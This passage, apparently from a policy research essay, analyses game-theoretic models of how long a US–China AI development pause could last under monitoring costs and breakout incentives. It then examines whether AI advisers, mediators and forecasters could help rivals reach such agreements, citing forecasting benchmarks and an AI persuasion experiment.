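In the model, both countries stop improving their AI during the pause but keep building data centres. Compute doubles every six months, but each country's research capacity doubles only every year because extra compute has diminishing returns. A follower that cheats a year into the pause has the same gap to close as on the first day but can do research twice as fast.

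| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring cost to each country | Payoff after that cost (racing gives 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but neither country would be willing to pay for it.

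Cooperation could last longer if the follower agreed to match the leader's safety research and both could verify it, because cooperating would then be safer and therefore more valuable. Gan estimates that cooperation would last until month 25.5 in that case.

Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8, effectively the end of the 36-month example, because the follower would no longer have time to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause. Slow responses would also shorten cooperation. It would last only until month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart its programme.

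Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. He chose the cost of monitoring and the values governments place on survival and strategic control, which nobody has measured, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. He also assumes that a follower gains a great deal just by overtaking the paused leader. But in his simulation, a leader that waited for the scheduled restart would still reach the final level first, so a breakout would be worthwhile only if the follower could use its temporary lead, perhaps to attack or coerce the leader.

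The direction of the result is more convincing than the dates, because a rival that cheats can close the same gap faster if research capacity keeps growing during a pause.

### Why closer rivals need more monitoring

A follower with as much compute as the leader relies less on copying, so its progress slows less as it nears the leader. If it starts six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than the countries would pay for even on the first day. If monitoring cost half as much, they could at least begin.

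If the two countries are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. Cooperation then depends on how large a lead has to be to be decisive. If a six-month lead is enough, no agreement is possible at the assumed cost. If it takes a 12-month lead, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

### What this implies for a five-year pause

Plan A's pause would last from 2035 to 2040, so month 18.9 is less than a third of the way through. Running Gan's equations forward gives a catch-up time of about three and a half months at the end of year three and two months at the end of year four. The pause would last until its final weeks only if monitoring cost about a sixth of what he assumes.

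An agreement could instead slow the growth of compute. If compute doubled only once a year, cooperation in the model would last roughly three years. Replacing training chips with inference-only chips might slow that growth much more, though a cheater could still benefit from better algorithms.

Harsher responses to cheating would also make cooperation last longer. If Plan A's threat to destroy new data centres reduced the payoff of detected cheating from 1 to 0, cooperation would last past month 30.

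Plan A's openness could work in the opposite direction. If companies publish their methods, the follower should catch up with the leader, and according to the model, closer rivals have less time to respond. Openness might also make monitoring cheaper, but it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

Governments could also agree to a pause shorter than five years and renew it if monitoring had improved enough. Gan's model doesn't cover repeated renewals, but he notes that they might make cooperation easier, because each side would have more future benefits to lose by cheating.

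### Whether anyone would respond to a breach

The threat to restart has to be believable. In the main example, a country that catches a cheat gets a payoff of 1 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so it restarts. But restarting increases the danger of catastrophe. When Gan replaces his assumed risks with the 80% chance of catastrophe from his simulation, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than race it. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it.

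After 6.1 months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough that threatening to race can deter cheating, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. Some people want a pause because they consider racing nearly suicidal. If they are right, threatening to race isn't very credible, and they need a response to cheating that doesn't add to the danger, such as cutting off the cheat's supply of chips.

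Governments may also be reluctant to respond for political reasons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington usually avoids calling out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles fits this argument. The United States left it in 2019, five years after publicly accusing Russia of violating it. Such a delay would be far too long under Gan's assumptions. But a few banned missiles didn't threaten to give Russia a decisive advantage, and a government might act much faster if it thought an AI breakout would.

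Finke expects that breaking an agreement would mainly damage a country's reputation, unless members can switch off one another's AI infrastructure. That damage would be a weak deterrent if the country expected to become far more powerful than everyone whose trust it had lost.

### Models that reach different results

Gan assumes that each country would most like to race alone. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how this can change when racing is dangerous enough. In their game, the first country to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A careful country has a chance *x* of beating one that accelerates, and acceleration by either imposes a cost *c* on both. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

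(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 20%, the left side is 2.4. When *c* is above 2.4, neither country gains by accelerating alone, so careful development is stable without inspectors. Mutual acceleration is also stable, which makes this an assurance game.

In another version, the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. Restraint is easier when AGI seems far off, because a country that cheats risks losing many rounds of ordinary benefits. This works only if mutual restraint brings more benefit than mutual acceleration before AGI is built, and if each country can detect the other's cheating. The chance of AGI is the same in every round. If it rose as the technology improved, restraint would probably become harder over time, as it does in Gan's model, though for a different reason.

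Roussel and colleagues allow for a more hopeful result. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and count a safe win as worth 1. Their equations give three ranges for two equally advanced states in a winner-takes-all race, if the states are fairly sure what building superintelligence requires:

| Cost of catastrophe, relative to the value of a safe win | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
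| Between 1.6 and 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

When the states are less sure whether anyone can build superintelligence, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Pausing becomes more attractive because a state that races is less likely to win.

In the top range, neither state needs to monitor the other, provided that both fear catastrophe that much.

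Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously, citing the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. This evidence is rather old, and Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that risks could create conditions for cooperation if they accumulate over time. The models therefore differ less about strategy than about how leaders compare losing control of AI with losing to a rival. A serious accident could quickly change how leaders make that comparison.

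### When inspection is itself a threat

In Gan's model, monitoring costs money but reveals only whether a country is cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, instead treat the cost of inspectors as negligible compared with that of weapons or war, but allow for inspections that reveal other secrets.

Inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their government gains a military advantage large enough to make it prefer attacking or starting an arms race. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than this limit allows, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed only whether the other side was cheating, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

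Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq feared the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which they could count through espionage, but not armies or air forces. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

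Checking a limit on very large training runs would be more like checking the limit on warships, and would expose far fewer secrets than checking limits on research. The trade-off between verification and secrecy is probably worse for China than for the United States, because China's government keeps more of its affairs secret and so has more to lose from inspections.

The best reply is that devices which report only whether a site has complied would weaken the trade-off, provided they were cheap and both sides trusted them. Gan's example assumes that monitoring costs 27 per unit, and an agreement can't start if it costs more than 47. Exposing secrets worth another 20 per unit to each country would use up that whole margin.

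### Countries that stay outside

Countries outside an agreement could keep developing AI while its members held back. An outsider with 1% of the compute needed for a frontier training run would have enough after 40 months if its compute doubled every six months, well before the end of a five-year pause. It could also start from models already released.

This is a worst case, since the members would probably control most of the chip supply and could refuse to sell to the outsider. Finke also expects them to press it to join, because an AI disaster could harm every country. But the outsider would have a reason to resist, since it benefits from the members' restraint without restraining itself.

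Even a small outsider could break up an agreement if one member left to stay ahead of the outsider, because the remaining members would then have to worry about that member as well. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI is one of the likelier grounds for leaving a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. International law permits this only after a fundamental change that the parties didn't foresee, and they could easily disagree about whether a change qualified. They could reduce the risk of such a dispute by agreeing in advance how much compute an outsider must have before members may raise their own limits.

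### Ratification and changes of government

Gan models each country as a single decision-maker with fixed aims. Roussel and colleagues make a similar assumption, but acknowledge that American parties compete for the presidency every four years, which can favour short-term choices over the country's long-term interests.

In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 are present. Democrats will hold 56 seats after the November 2026 elections, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, so they would need at least 11 Republican votes. Congress also can't make a president negotiate or ratify a treaty, and Trump opposes slowing AI development. A veto-proof majority could pass domestic limits without him, but Wiblin thinks strong limits would probably require another shock at least as large as the attack on Hugging Face.

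Public opinion is less of an obstacle. Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. But people who support safety rules might still object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

A president could make an agreement without the Senate's approval, but a successor could drop it more easily than a treaty. Barack Obama concluded the Iran nuclear deal this way in 2015, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018. An agreement on Plan A's schedule, signed in 2029, would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 before development restarted in 2040. China might also have a new leader by then, since Xi will turn 82 in 2035.

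New leaders can also save an agreement. One of the Biden administration's first acts in national security was to extend New START shortly before it was due to expire in February 2021, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. In a 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues more broadly that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

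That may help rivals reach an agreement, but a long pause would still have to survive several changes of government. If each new government had a 90% chance of keeping the pause, it would have a 73% chance of surviving three changes.

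## How AI advice could make agreement easier

In most of these models, whether rivals hold back depends on what their leaders believe about the danger of a race and about each other. Leaders can be wrong about both, so better advice might make an agreement possible without changing what anyone wants. An AI adviser is a system that tells a decision-maker what is likely true and what each option would lead to, and leaves the decision to them.

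### What counts as advice

People also propose using AI for persuasion, mediation, delegation and monitoring. These are easy to confuse with advice, partly because human diplomats often do several of them at once.

In the spring of 1990, India and Pakistan moved troops towards their border during a crisis over Kashmir. Historians disagree about how close they came to war. President George H. W. Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to both capitals, and the crisis passed. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) cites an account by the political scientist Devin Hagerty, who thought the mission worked because Gates persuaded both governments that a war would harm them, and because he promised to use American spy satellites to monitor whether they complied and to share what he learned.

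An AI adviser to India's prime minister could have estimated how likely Pakistan was to attack, how likely a war was to become nuclear, and how Pakistan would probably react if India withdrew some of its tanks. The prime minister would still have decided what to do.

Persuasion aims at a particular decision. A system built to prevent the war might have exaggerated the nuclear danger, or mentioned only the facts that favoured withdrawal. Gates's warning may have been entirely true, but he gave it to make both sides back down, so it was persuasion as well as advice.

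An AI mediator hears several parties and proposes terms to all of them. In the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, it could have asked each government privately which units it was willing to move, then suggested a schedule for both armies to pull back. An AI delegate negotiates or acts for one party, within the authority that party gives it. Pakistan's delegate might have bargained over the schedule under instructions not to agree to withdraw from certain positions. After a deal, an AI monitor could have checked satellite images to see whether the units had left.

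The consequences of an AI's mistakes depend on its role. A prime minister can ignore bad advice, but an AI delegate might already have agreed to something before anybody notices its error, and an AI mediator holds both sides' secrets. Governments give up the least control when an AI only advises them, so advice is the easiest of the five roles for them to accept.

### Shulman's case for AI advisers

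In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and lock-in*, argued for AI advisers in government. Officials, politicians and voters mostly do mental work, so he expects AI to change politics at least as much as engineering. He thinks advisers would be especially useful on questions that evidence never fully settles, such as what a foreign leader intends. If the evidence supports a 70% probability, people who find the claim convenient tend to act as though it were certain, and their opponents as though it were false. An adviser that reliably answered "70%" would improve many decisions, even if it were far from omniscient.

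Shulman's main example is COVID-19, which he says did more than $10 trillion of damage. After the SARS and MERS outbreaks, experts already considered coronaviruses a serious threat, and he thinks spending $100 billion in one year to prevent a pandemic in the next would have been worthwhile. When the virus appeared in Wuhan, local officials may have played it down to protect their careers. AI advisers could have shown China's leaders how badly an uncontained outbreak would hurt the country and the party. A local official who raised the alarm could also have defended himself by saying that he had followed AI advice his superiors trusted.

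In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped other laboratories from testing while its own test was faulty. Shulman imagines an AI adviser explaining to the president what this delay would do to his chances of re-election. He also thinks that governments should have spent at least ten times as much on producing vaccines quickly, and that European countries lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved by haggling over the price. An adviser could have pointed out specific delays, such as a committee going home for the weekend before making an urgent decision.

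The advisers in this story provide information and give politicians somebody to cite when a sensible decision is risky for their careers. Both would be useful in arms control, where a leader who makes a concession can expect critics to call it weakness.

But a pandemic is a much easier case than a race between states, because nearly everyone wanted it to end. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, objected that politics is about power as well as understanding. An opposition party might ask its adviser how to delay a vaccine until after an election. Shulman replied that most people would consider this horrible, and that honest advice would help them see who was to blame. He thinks the political effect could be enormous if even 5% of voters changed their votes because of such advice. That may be true within a democracy, but the United States and China have no common electorate to punish either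 for exploiting the other's restraint.

Shulman thinks the best outcome might be an international deal to regulate the pace of AI progress around the time that AI fully automates AI research. The next best would be a race between large blocs in which the leader was far enough ahead to spend six or 12 months on safety instead of two. The worst would be a close race between companies. He opposed the six-month pause that a 2023 open letter called for. He thinks a pause would do more good later, when AI is more powerful, and that a voluntary one would give an advantage to whoever cared least about the risks. He said he might think differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported.

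Warnings about AI can also encourage a race. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman points out that people who want to go faster can appeal to safety by asking how frightening it would be if another country developed advanced AI first. He expects a significant slowdown only if the great powers can agree on something that limits their fear of each other's military advantage.

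### How advice could lead to a deal

80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* distinguishes epistemic tools, which help people understand what is true and what is likely to happen, from coordination tools, which help groups with competing interests make decisions together. AI advice is mainly an epistemic tool, but an AI adviser could also help a government look for a deal, draft it and plan for disputes.

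AI advice could start by giving rivals a shared picture of the danger. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber's argument for this rests on three assumptions: people trust their AI advisers, the advisers deserve that trust because they use reliable methods, and different advisers have enough in common to trust one another's reasoning. If these hold, the advisers would recommend avoiding an intelligence explosion if, and only if, it really was dangerous, and people could coordinate around that recommendation. Goldhaber doesn't claim to know what the advisers would conclude, and he thinks building them to promote a particular policy would destroy the trust that made them useful.

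AI advisers could also find deals that human negotiators miss. Suppose the United States and China are negotiating over inspections and chip exports. Getting its way on inspections is worth 8 points to the United States and 2 to China, and the reverse is true for chip exports. Splitting both issues evenly gives each country 5 points, but if each gets its way on the issue it cares about more, each gets 8. Diplomats have always made trades like this, but with 20 yes-or-no issues there are more than a million possible deals. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could simulate thousands of hours of negotiation before proposing a deal.

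Finding a trade that benefits both sides requires knowing what each side wants, but a government that admits it cares little about chips weakens its bargaining position. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites a classic result that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of a good, no set of rules can guarantee that they will trade whenever both would benefit. Forethought accepts that similar theorems apply to AI mediators, so a party will sometimes benefit from misleading one. It hopes to design systems in which lying rarely helps, or in which parties find it hard to tell when it would.

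AI could also help draft agreements, which is a more modest use but perhaps a more practical one. Forethought describes "charter tech" that would model the incentives a treaty or constitution creates, look for ways to abuse it and suggest safer wording. It ought to detect, for example, that a single country could make the limits in Finke's proposal lapse. A country could also use the tool to find a loophole and keep quiet about it, so Forethought thinks the tool would do more good if everyone had access to it.

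Cheaper arbitration could make it worth signing some agreements that would otherwise lead to endless disputes. In Forethought's design, an AI adjudicator explains how it interprets a contract, and the parties confirm that interpretation before they sign. If they later disagree, it collects evidence, interviews both sides and publishes its reasons, and either side can pay for a human to review the decision. Governments could use the first step alone. They could test the system on hundreds of imaginary disputes, such as whether a certain experiment counts as forbidden research, and rewrite the clauses they disagreed on. Forethought says today's systems aren't neutral enough for the full version. A state that lost a case could also ignore the ruling, which a company usually can't do.

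The last mechanism is common knowledge. Two leaders may both think a race would be a disaster, but neither can rely on this unless each knows that the other thinks so, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Goldhaber expects widespread AI advice to help, because people who know that everyone else has a similarly good adviser can infer that everyone else is getting similar advice. He imagines a large majority of the public discovering that it agrees and demanding an end to the race, and governments using shared strategic advice to turn an adversarial game into a cooperative one.

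### How a warning changes the game

The race between A and B can be used to test that last claim. In the original game, a country that races alone gets 4, and mutual restraint gives each country 3. Now let *r* be the risk that racing alone ends in a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone. Racing alone is then worth

4(1 − *r*),

which is less than 3 once *r* is above 25%. If leaders had thought the risk was negligible, and their advisers convinced them that it was 30%, they would expect 2.8 from racing alone. Neither would want to exploit the other's restraint.

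But if its rival races, a country still gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so racing is still its best reply. The warning has turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

How much each country must trust the other depends on the risk. If A thinks there is a chance *q* that B will hold back, A expects 3*q* from restraint and 4(1 − *r*)*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Restraint is at least as good when

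*q* ≥ 1/(4*r*).

At a risk of 30%, A has to be 83% sure of B. If the warning also lowered the value of mutual racing from 1 to 0.7, A would still have to be 78% sure. The table keeps that value at 1. Its last column shows what happens if each country also has a 50% chance of catching the other in time.

| Risk that leaders perceive | Value of racing alone | Trust needed without monitoring | Trust needed with a 50% chance of detection |
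|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | No amount is enough | 50% |
| 10% | 3.6 | No amount is enough | 42% |
| 20% | 3.2 | No amount is enough | 36% |
| 25% | 3.0 | 100% | 33% |
| 30% | 2.8 | 83% | 31% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 50% | 25% |

Advice and verification therefore work best together. At a perceived risk of 30%, an agreement without monitoring requires more trust than the United States and China are likely to reach. With monitoring that catches half of all cheating, a one-in-three chance that the rival will comply is enough.

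Advice also helps when it is too weak to change the type of game. If leaders perceive a 20% risk, racing alone is still tempting, but a 9% chance of detection is enough to remove the temptation, compared with 33% if they perceive no risk.

Both sides have to hear the warning and accept it. If A's leaders believe the risk is 30% and B's believe it is 10%, B will race unless monitoring deters it, and A should race too if it knows this. Common knowledge is useful for the same reason. A may be certain that the risk is 30%, but if it puts only an 80% chance on B agreeing and acting accordingly, it still does better to race. So Goldhaber is partly right. Shared advice can create a cooperative game, but both sides may still end up racing.

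### What the case for advice assumes

AI advice can lead to restraint only if rivals are failing to cooperate partly because they are mistaken, and AI can correct those mistakes. Leaders must also listen to the advice, and both sides must believe it. Finally, restraint must be the better choice given the facts.

There is good evidence that rivals make damaging mistakes about each other. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* describes a near-consensus among scholars that states can go to war because each lacks information about the other. Fearon gives Russia's misjudgement of Japan in 1904 as one example. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that rivals in AI could easily mistake each other's reasonable precautions for aggression.

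The atomic bomb is the closest precedent for a technology race driven by error. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) say in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the United States put speed before safety partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail. But the Manhattan Project continued even after American investigators found evidence in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Fear of Germany had helped start the project, but by then the government had other reasons to finish it.

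Some disagreements also come from differences in values rather than factual mistakes. An American official could have all the facts right and still think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control of a superintelligence. An AI adviser could change the probabilities the official assigns to each outcome, but it couldn't prove that one is worse.

Whether AI could correct the relevant errors is harder to judge. Shulman describes how developers could train a forecaster by taking a model whose training data ends in 2021, for example, and rewarding it for accurate predictions about 2022. This works well for events that are mostly independent of one another, such as what happens to a million different workers. Training a model to predict recessions and wars is much harder, because there is only one history to learn from. A model rewarded for predicting the 2008 financial crisis has also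 learned something about unemployment in 2009, so predicting that unemployment is no longer a fair test.

The risk of catastrophe from superintelligence is even harder to estimate, because such a catastrophe has never happened. An adviser could have an excellent record on elections and oil prices and still be badly wrong about *r*. Shulman proposes finding methods of reasoning that work on difficult questions with known answers, for instance by testing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1900 could anticipate quantum mechanics. Success would be impressive evidence of good judgement, but an honest adviser might still put the risk between 10 and 50%. In the simple game, restraint is worse than racing alone if the risk is 10% and better if it is 50%, so leaders could keep whatever view they already held.

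Shulman has a good argument that leaders would listen to AI advisers. They are already in power, they can have allies build or audit their advisers, and they want policies that work. A president doesn't need to convince the whole country that an AI system is reliable before using it. But an adviser that serves a leader's aims will serve all of them, including bad ones. In the COVID-19 example, the president's wish to be re-elected happened to favour faster vaccines. A president who wanted to be remembered for winning the AI race might get excellent advice on winning it rather than on reaching an agreement with rivals.

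Timing is a more practical worry. One of Goldhaber's own doubts is that trustworthy advisers may take longer to build than more capable AI. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses do, and 80,000 Hours warns that without a special effort, good decision-making tools might not arrive until after AGI, when it could be too late. A government that first trusted its adviser during an intelligence explosion would have very little time to negotiate.

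Both sides could believe the same conclusions without using the same AI adviser. Shulman points out that scientists of every religion agree roughly when the dinosaurs lived, which gives people who can't check the evidence a strong reason to believe them. If American and Chinese researchers trained separate systems to predict the world accurately, and both gave similar estimates of the danger, each government would have a similar reason to take those estimates seriously.

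He considers this fairly easy once the technology is mature but difficult at the beginning, when one country is well ahead. The lagging country can't easily judge the leader's best model, and the leader won't want to hand over the weights, because they are the source of its bargaining power. He suggests that the weaker side use its own models to cross-examine the leader's model, since checking an argument is often easier than finding it. This might work for a technical claim about why a system is dangerous, but it would be less useful for a claim about the leader's intentions. Any answer would also be harder to accept because the leader might have given its model a hidden loyalty.

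### When accurate advice makes things worse

The last assumption, that the truth favours restraint, is the least secure. If leaders believe the risk of catastrophe is 30% and an adviser correctly tells them it is 10%, the value of racing alone rises from 2.8 to 3.6. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The team's calculations showed that this was very unlikely, which removed a reason to wait.

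An accurate adviser might also tell the leading country that it could win. Suppose that country thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught if it breaks an agreement. Ignoring the risk of catastrophe, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, which is less than complying, so the country complies. If the adviser finds that the real chance is only 10%, cheating is worth 3.7, which is more than complying, so correcting the country's error removes its reason to keep the agreement.

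Information can make a race more dangerous even when it gives nobody a reason to cheat. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If it isn't, everyone gets 0.

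The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from their equations. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so a high μ means skill matters more than taking risks.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, high enmity (μ = 2, *e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters little, moderate enmity (μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

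In both rows, the teams are safest when they know nothing about either team's capability. When both capabilities are public, the size of the winner's lead limits how careful it is. With *e* at 1, a team ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. It would choose complete safety only with a lead of 1 or more.

This result depends partly on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and his co-authors allow for luck. In their model, state *i* beats state *j* with probability

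e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ)),

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 99% chance when *m* is 10. If rivals discover that they are far apart, they compete less. If they discover that they are close, they drastically cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually larger, so making capabilities public is less dangerous than having each state know only its own, except when small leads are highly decisive.

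That exception may well apply to AI. People who expect an intelligence explosion think that a lead of a few months could decide everything, and the leading companies are usually only weeks apart. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that a very hostile laggard that is close to the leader may deploy a risky technology to gain an advantage. Such a laggard would want to know how close it was, but an adviser that told it could do harm.

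Accurate forecasts can also lead to war. In Fearon's model of shifting power, a declining state attacks if it expects its rival to become strong enough. If the rival has a 40% chance of winning today, the discount factor δ is 0.9 and the cost of fighting is 0.2, the declining state should attack when it expects that chance to rise above about 45%. A state that wrongly expected 42% would not attack, but it would have a reason to if its adviser corrected the figure to 60%. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over ordinary AI development, since both have nuclear weapons. But they think either might risk nuclear war to stop the other from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the other's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

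Some advice is useless once both sides have it. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give the example of two players who each search one of two places for a treasure worth 1, and share it if they both find it. Without advice, each gets ½ on average. If an AI tells only one player where to look, that player gets ¾. If it tells both, each gets ½ again. Mattsson and colleagues also prove a related theorem about games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. If public advice is good enough to always give the defender its best strategy, a similarly capable attacker can use that advice to work out its own best strategy.

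Both sides in an AI race lose if there is a catastrophe, so rivals can both gain from shared advice about the common danger or about how to design a treaty. Shared advice about how to beat each other mostly cancels out, and could make the race faster. But governments will ask who is ahead, and an adviser that withheld the answer to keep the peace would be trying to persuade governments rather than inform them. A government that found out would have good reason to distrust everything else the adviser had told it.

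### Which of Fearon's problems advice can address

Advice can address much of the information problem. Leaders who overestimate the benefits of racing, or who mistake a rival's caution for aggression, could change their minds without anyone revealing a secret. Advice is less effective where the missing facts are secret and a government has reason to lie about them. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* gives a condition under which peace is possible despite such uncertainty: what the states are dividing must be worth more than the combined amount that the strongest plausible version of each would expect to get from war. If two states dispute $100 and the strongest plausible version of each would expect $45 from fighting, an even split satisfies both, whatever their real strength. If each would expect $60, no split would satisfy two strong states, and a weak state can pretend to be strong.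 An adviser with independent evidence could help by ruling out the most extreme claims, so that $60 was no longer plausible.

The commitment problem is different because it can remain even when everyone knows the truth. In 1939, a perfect adviser might only have confirmed the Finns' reason for refusing Stalin's demand.

In the race game, a warning reduces the temptation to break a promise, but the temptation disappears only while the risk from racing stays above 25%. Most proposed pauses are meant to make AI safer, and if safety research cut the risk from 30% to 20%, racing alone would be worth 3.2, again more than mutual restraint. An agreement based only on fear would therefore weaken as the research succeeded, and an honest adviser would have to tell both governments this.

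AI advisers could help governments design inspections and penalties that would still work once the fear had faded. The governments would then have to accept these measures and set them up, since a country can't rely on advice to stop its rival from cheating. Gates took both a warning and an offer of satellite monitoring to India and Pakistan, and the warning alone might not have been enough.

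## What experiments show about AI advice, mediation and negotiation

Historians can't rerun the crisis between India and Pakistan without Gates's mission, but researchers can run an experiment with an AI system hundreds of times. In recent years they have tested AI systems as forecasters, persuaders, advisers, delegates, mediators and simulated leaders. Most of these experiments used imaginary crises or members of the public playing for small sums, so applying the results to governments takes some judgement.

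### How well AI systems forecast

An adviser can correct a leader's mistake about a rival only if its own estimate is better than the leader's. The main comparison between AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as conflicts and share prices. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so a model can't have seen them in training.

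ForecastBench uses Brier scores. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, the score is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081. The gap is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a 68% probability and giving it 72%.

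That gap seems to have closed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report by the system's developers, claimed that the system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made the same claim for several systems, led by one from Cassi AI.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes this. In *Not So Fast*, the company objects that the institute compares the newest AI systems with human forecasts it collected once, in 2024. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, it adds that the questions with known answers so far are mostly short-term, and that many are unlike the novel geopolitical questions its clients ask. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but both points are reasonable, and even the developers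 of AIA Forecaster call ForecastBench relatively easy.

On market questions, the forecasters also see the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters did worse than they would have by copying that price. After adjusting for the number of forecasters tested, none reliably beat it, including the superforecasters. An adviser that matched a good market would be very useful to a government, but most of the questions that matter in secret negotiations have no market price.

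Diplomats also need some forecasts that nobody can score. An American negotiator might ask an AI adviser how China would respond if the United States dropped a demand for inspections. If the United States keeps the demand, nobody finds out whether the adviser was right. A system could therefore have an excellent public forecasting record and still be unreliable about the options a leader is choosing between.

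### Why a persuasive system may be a bad adviser

Leaders also have to accept the advice, and AI systems are very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again. The AI systems included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

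| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with the control group | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but they still lost. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a control conversation, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence.

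The AI systems seem to have won mainly by giving people more information. They made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation and wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

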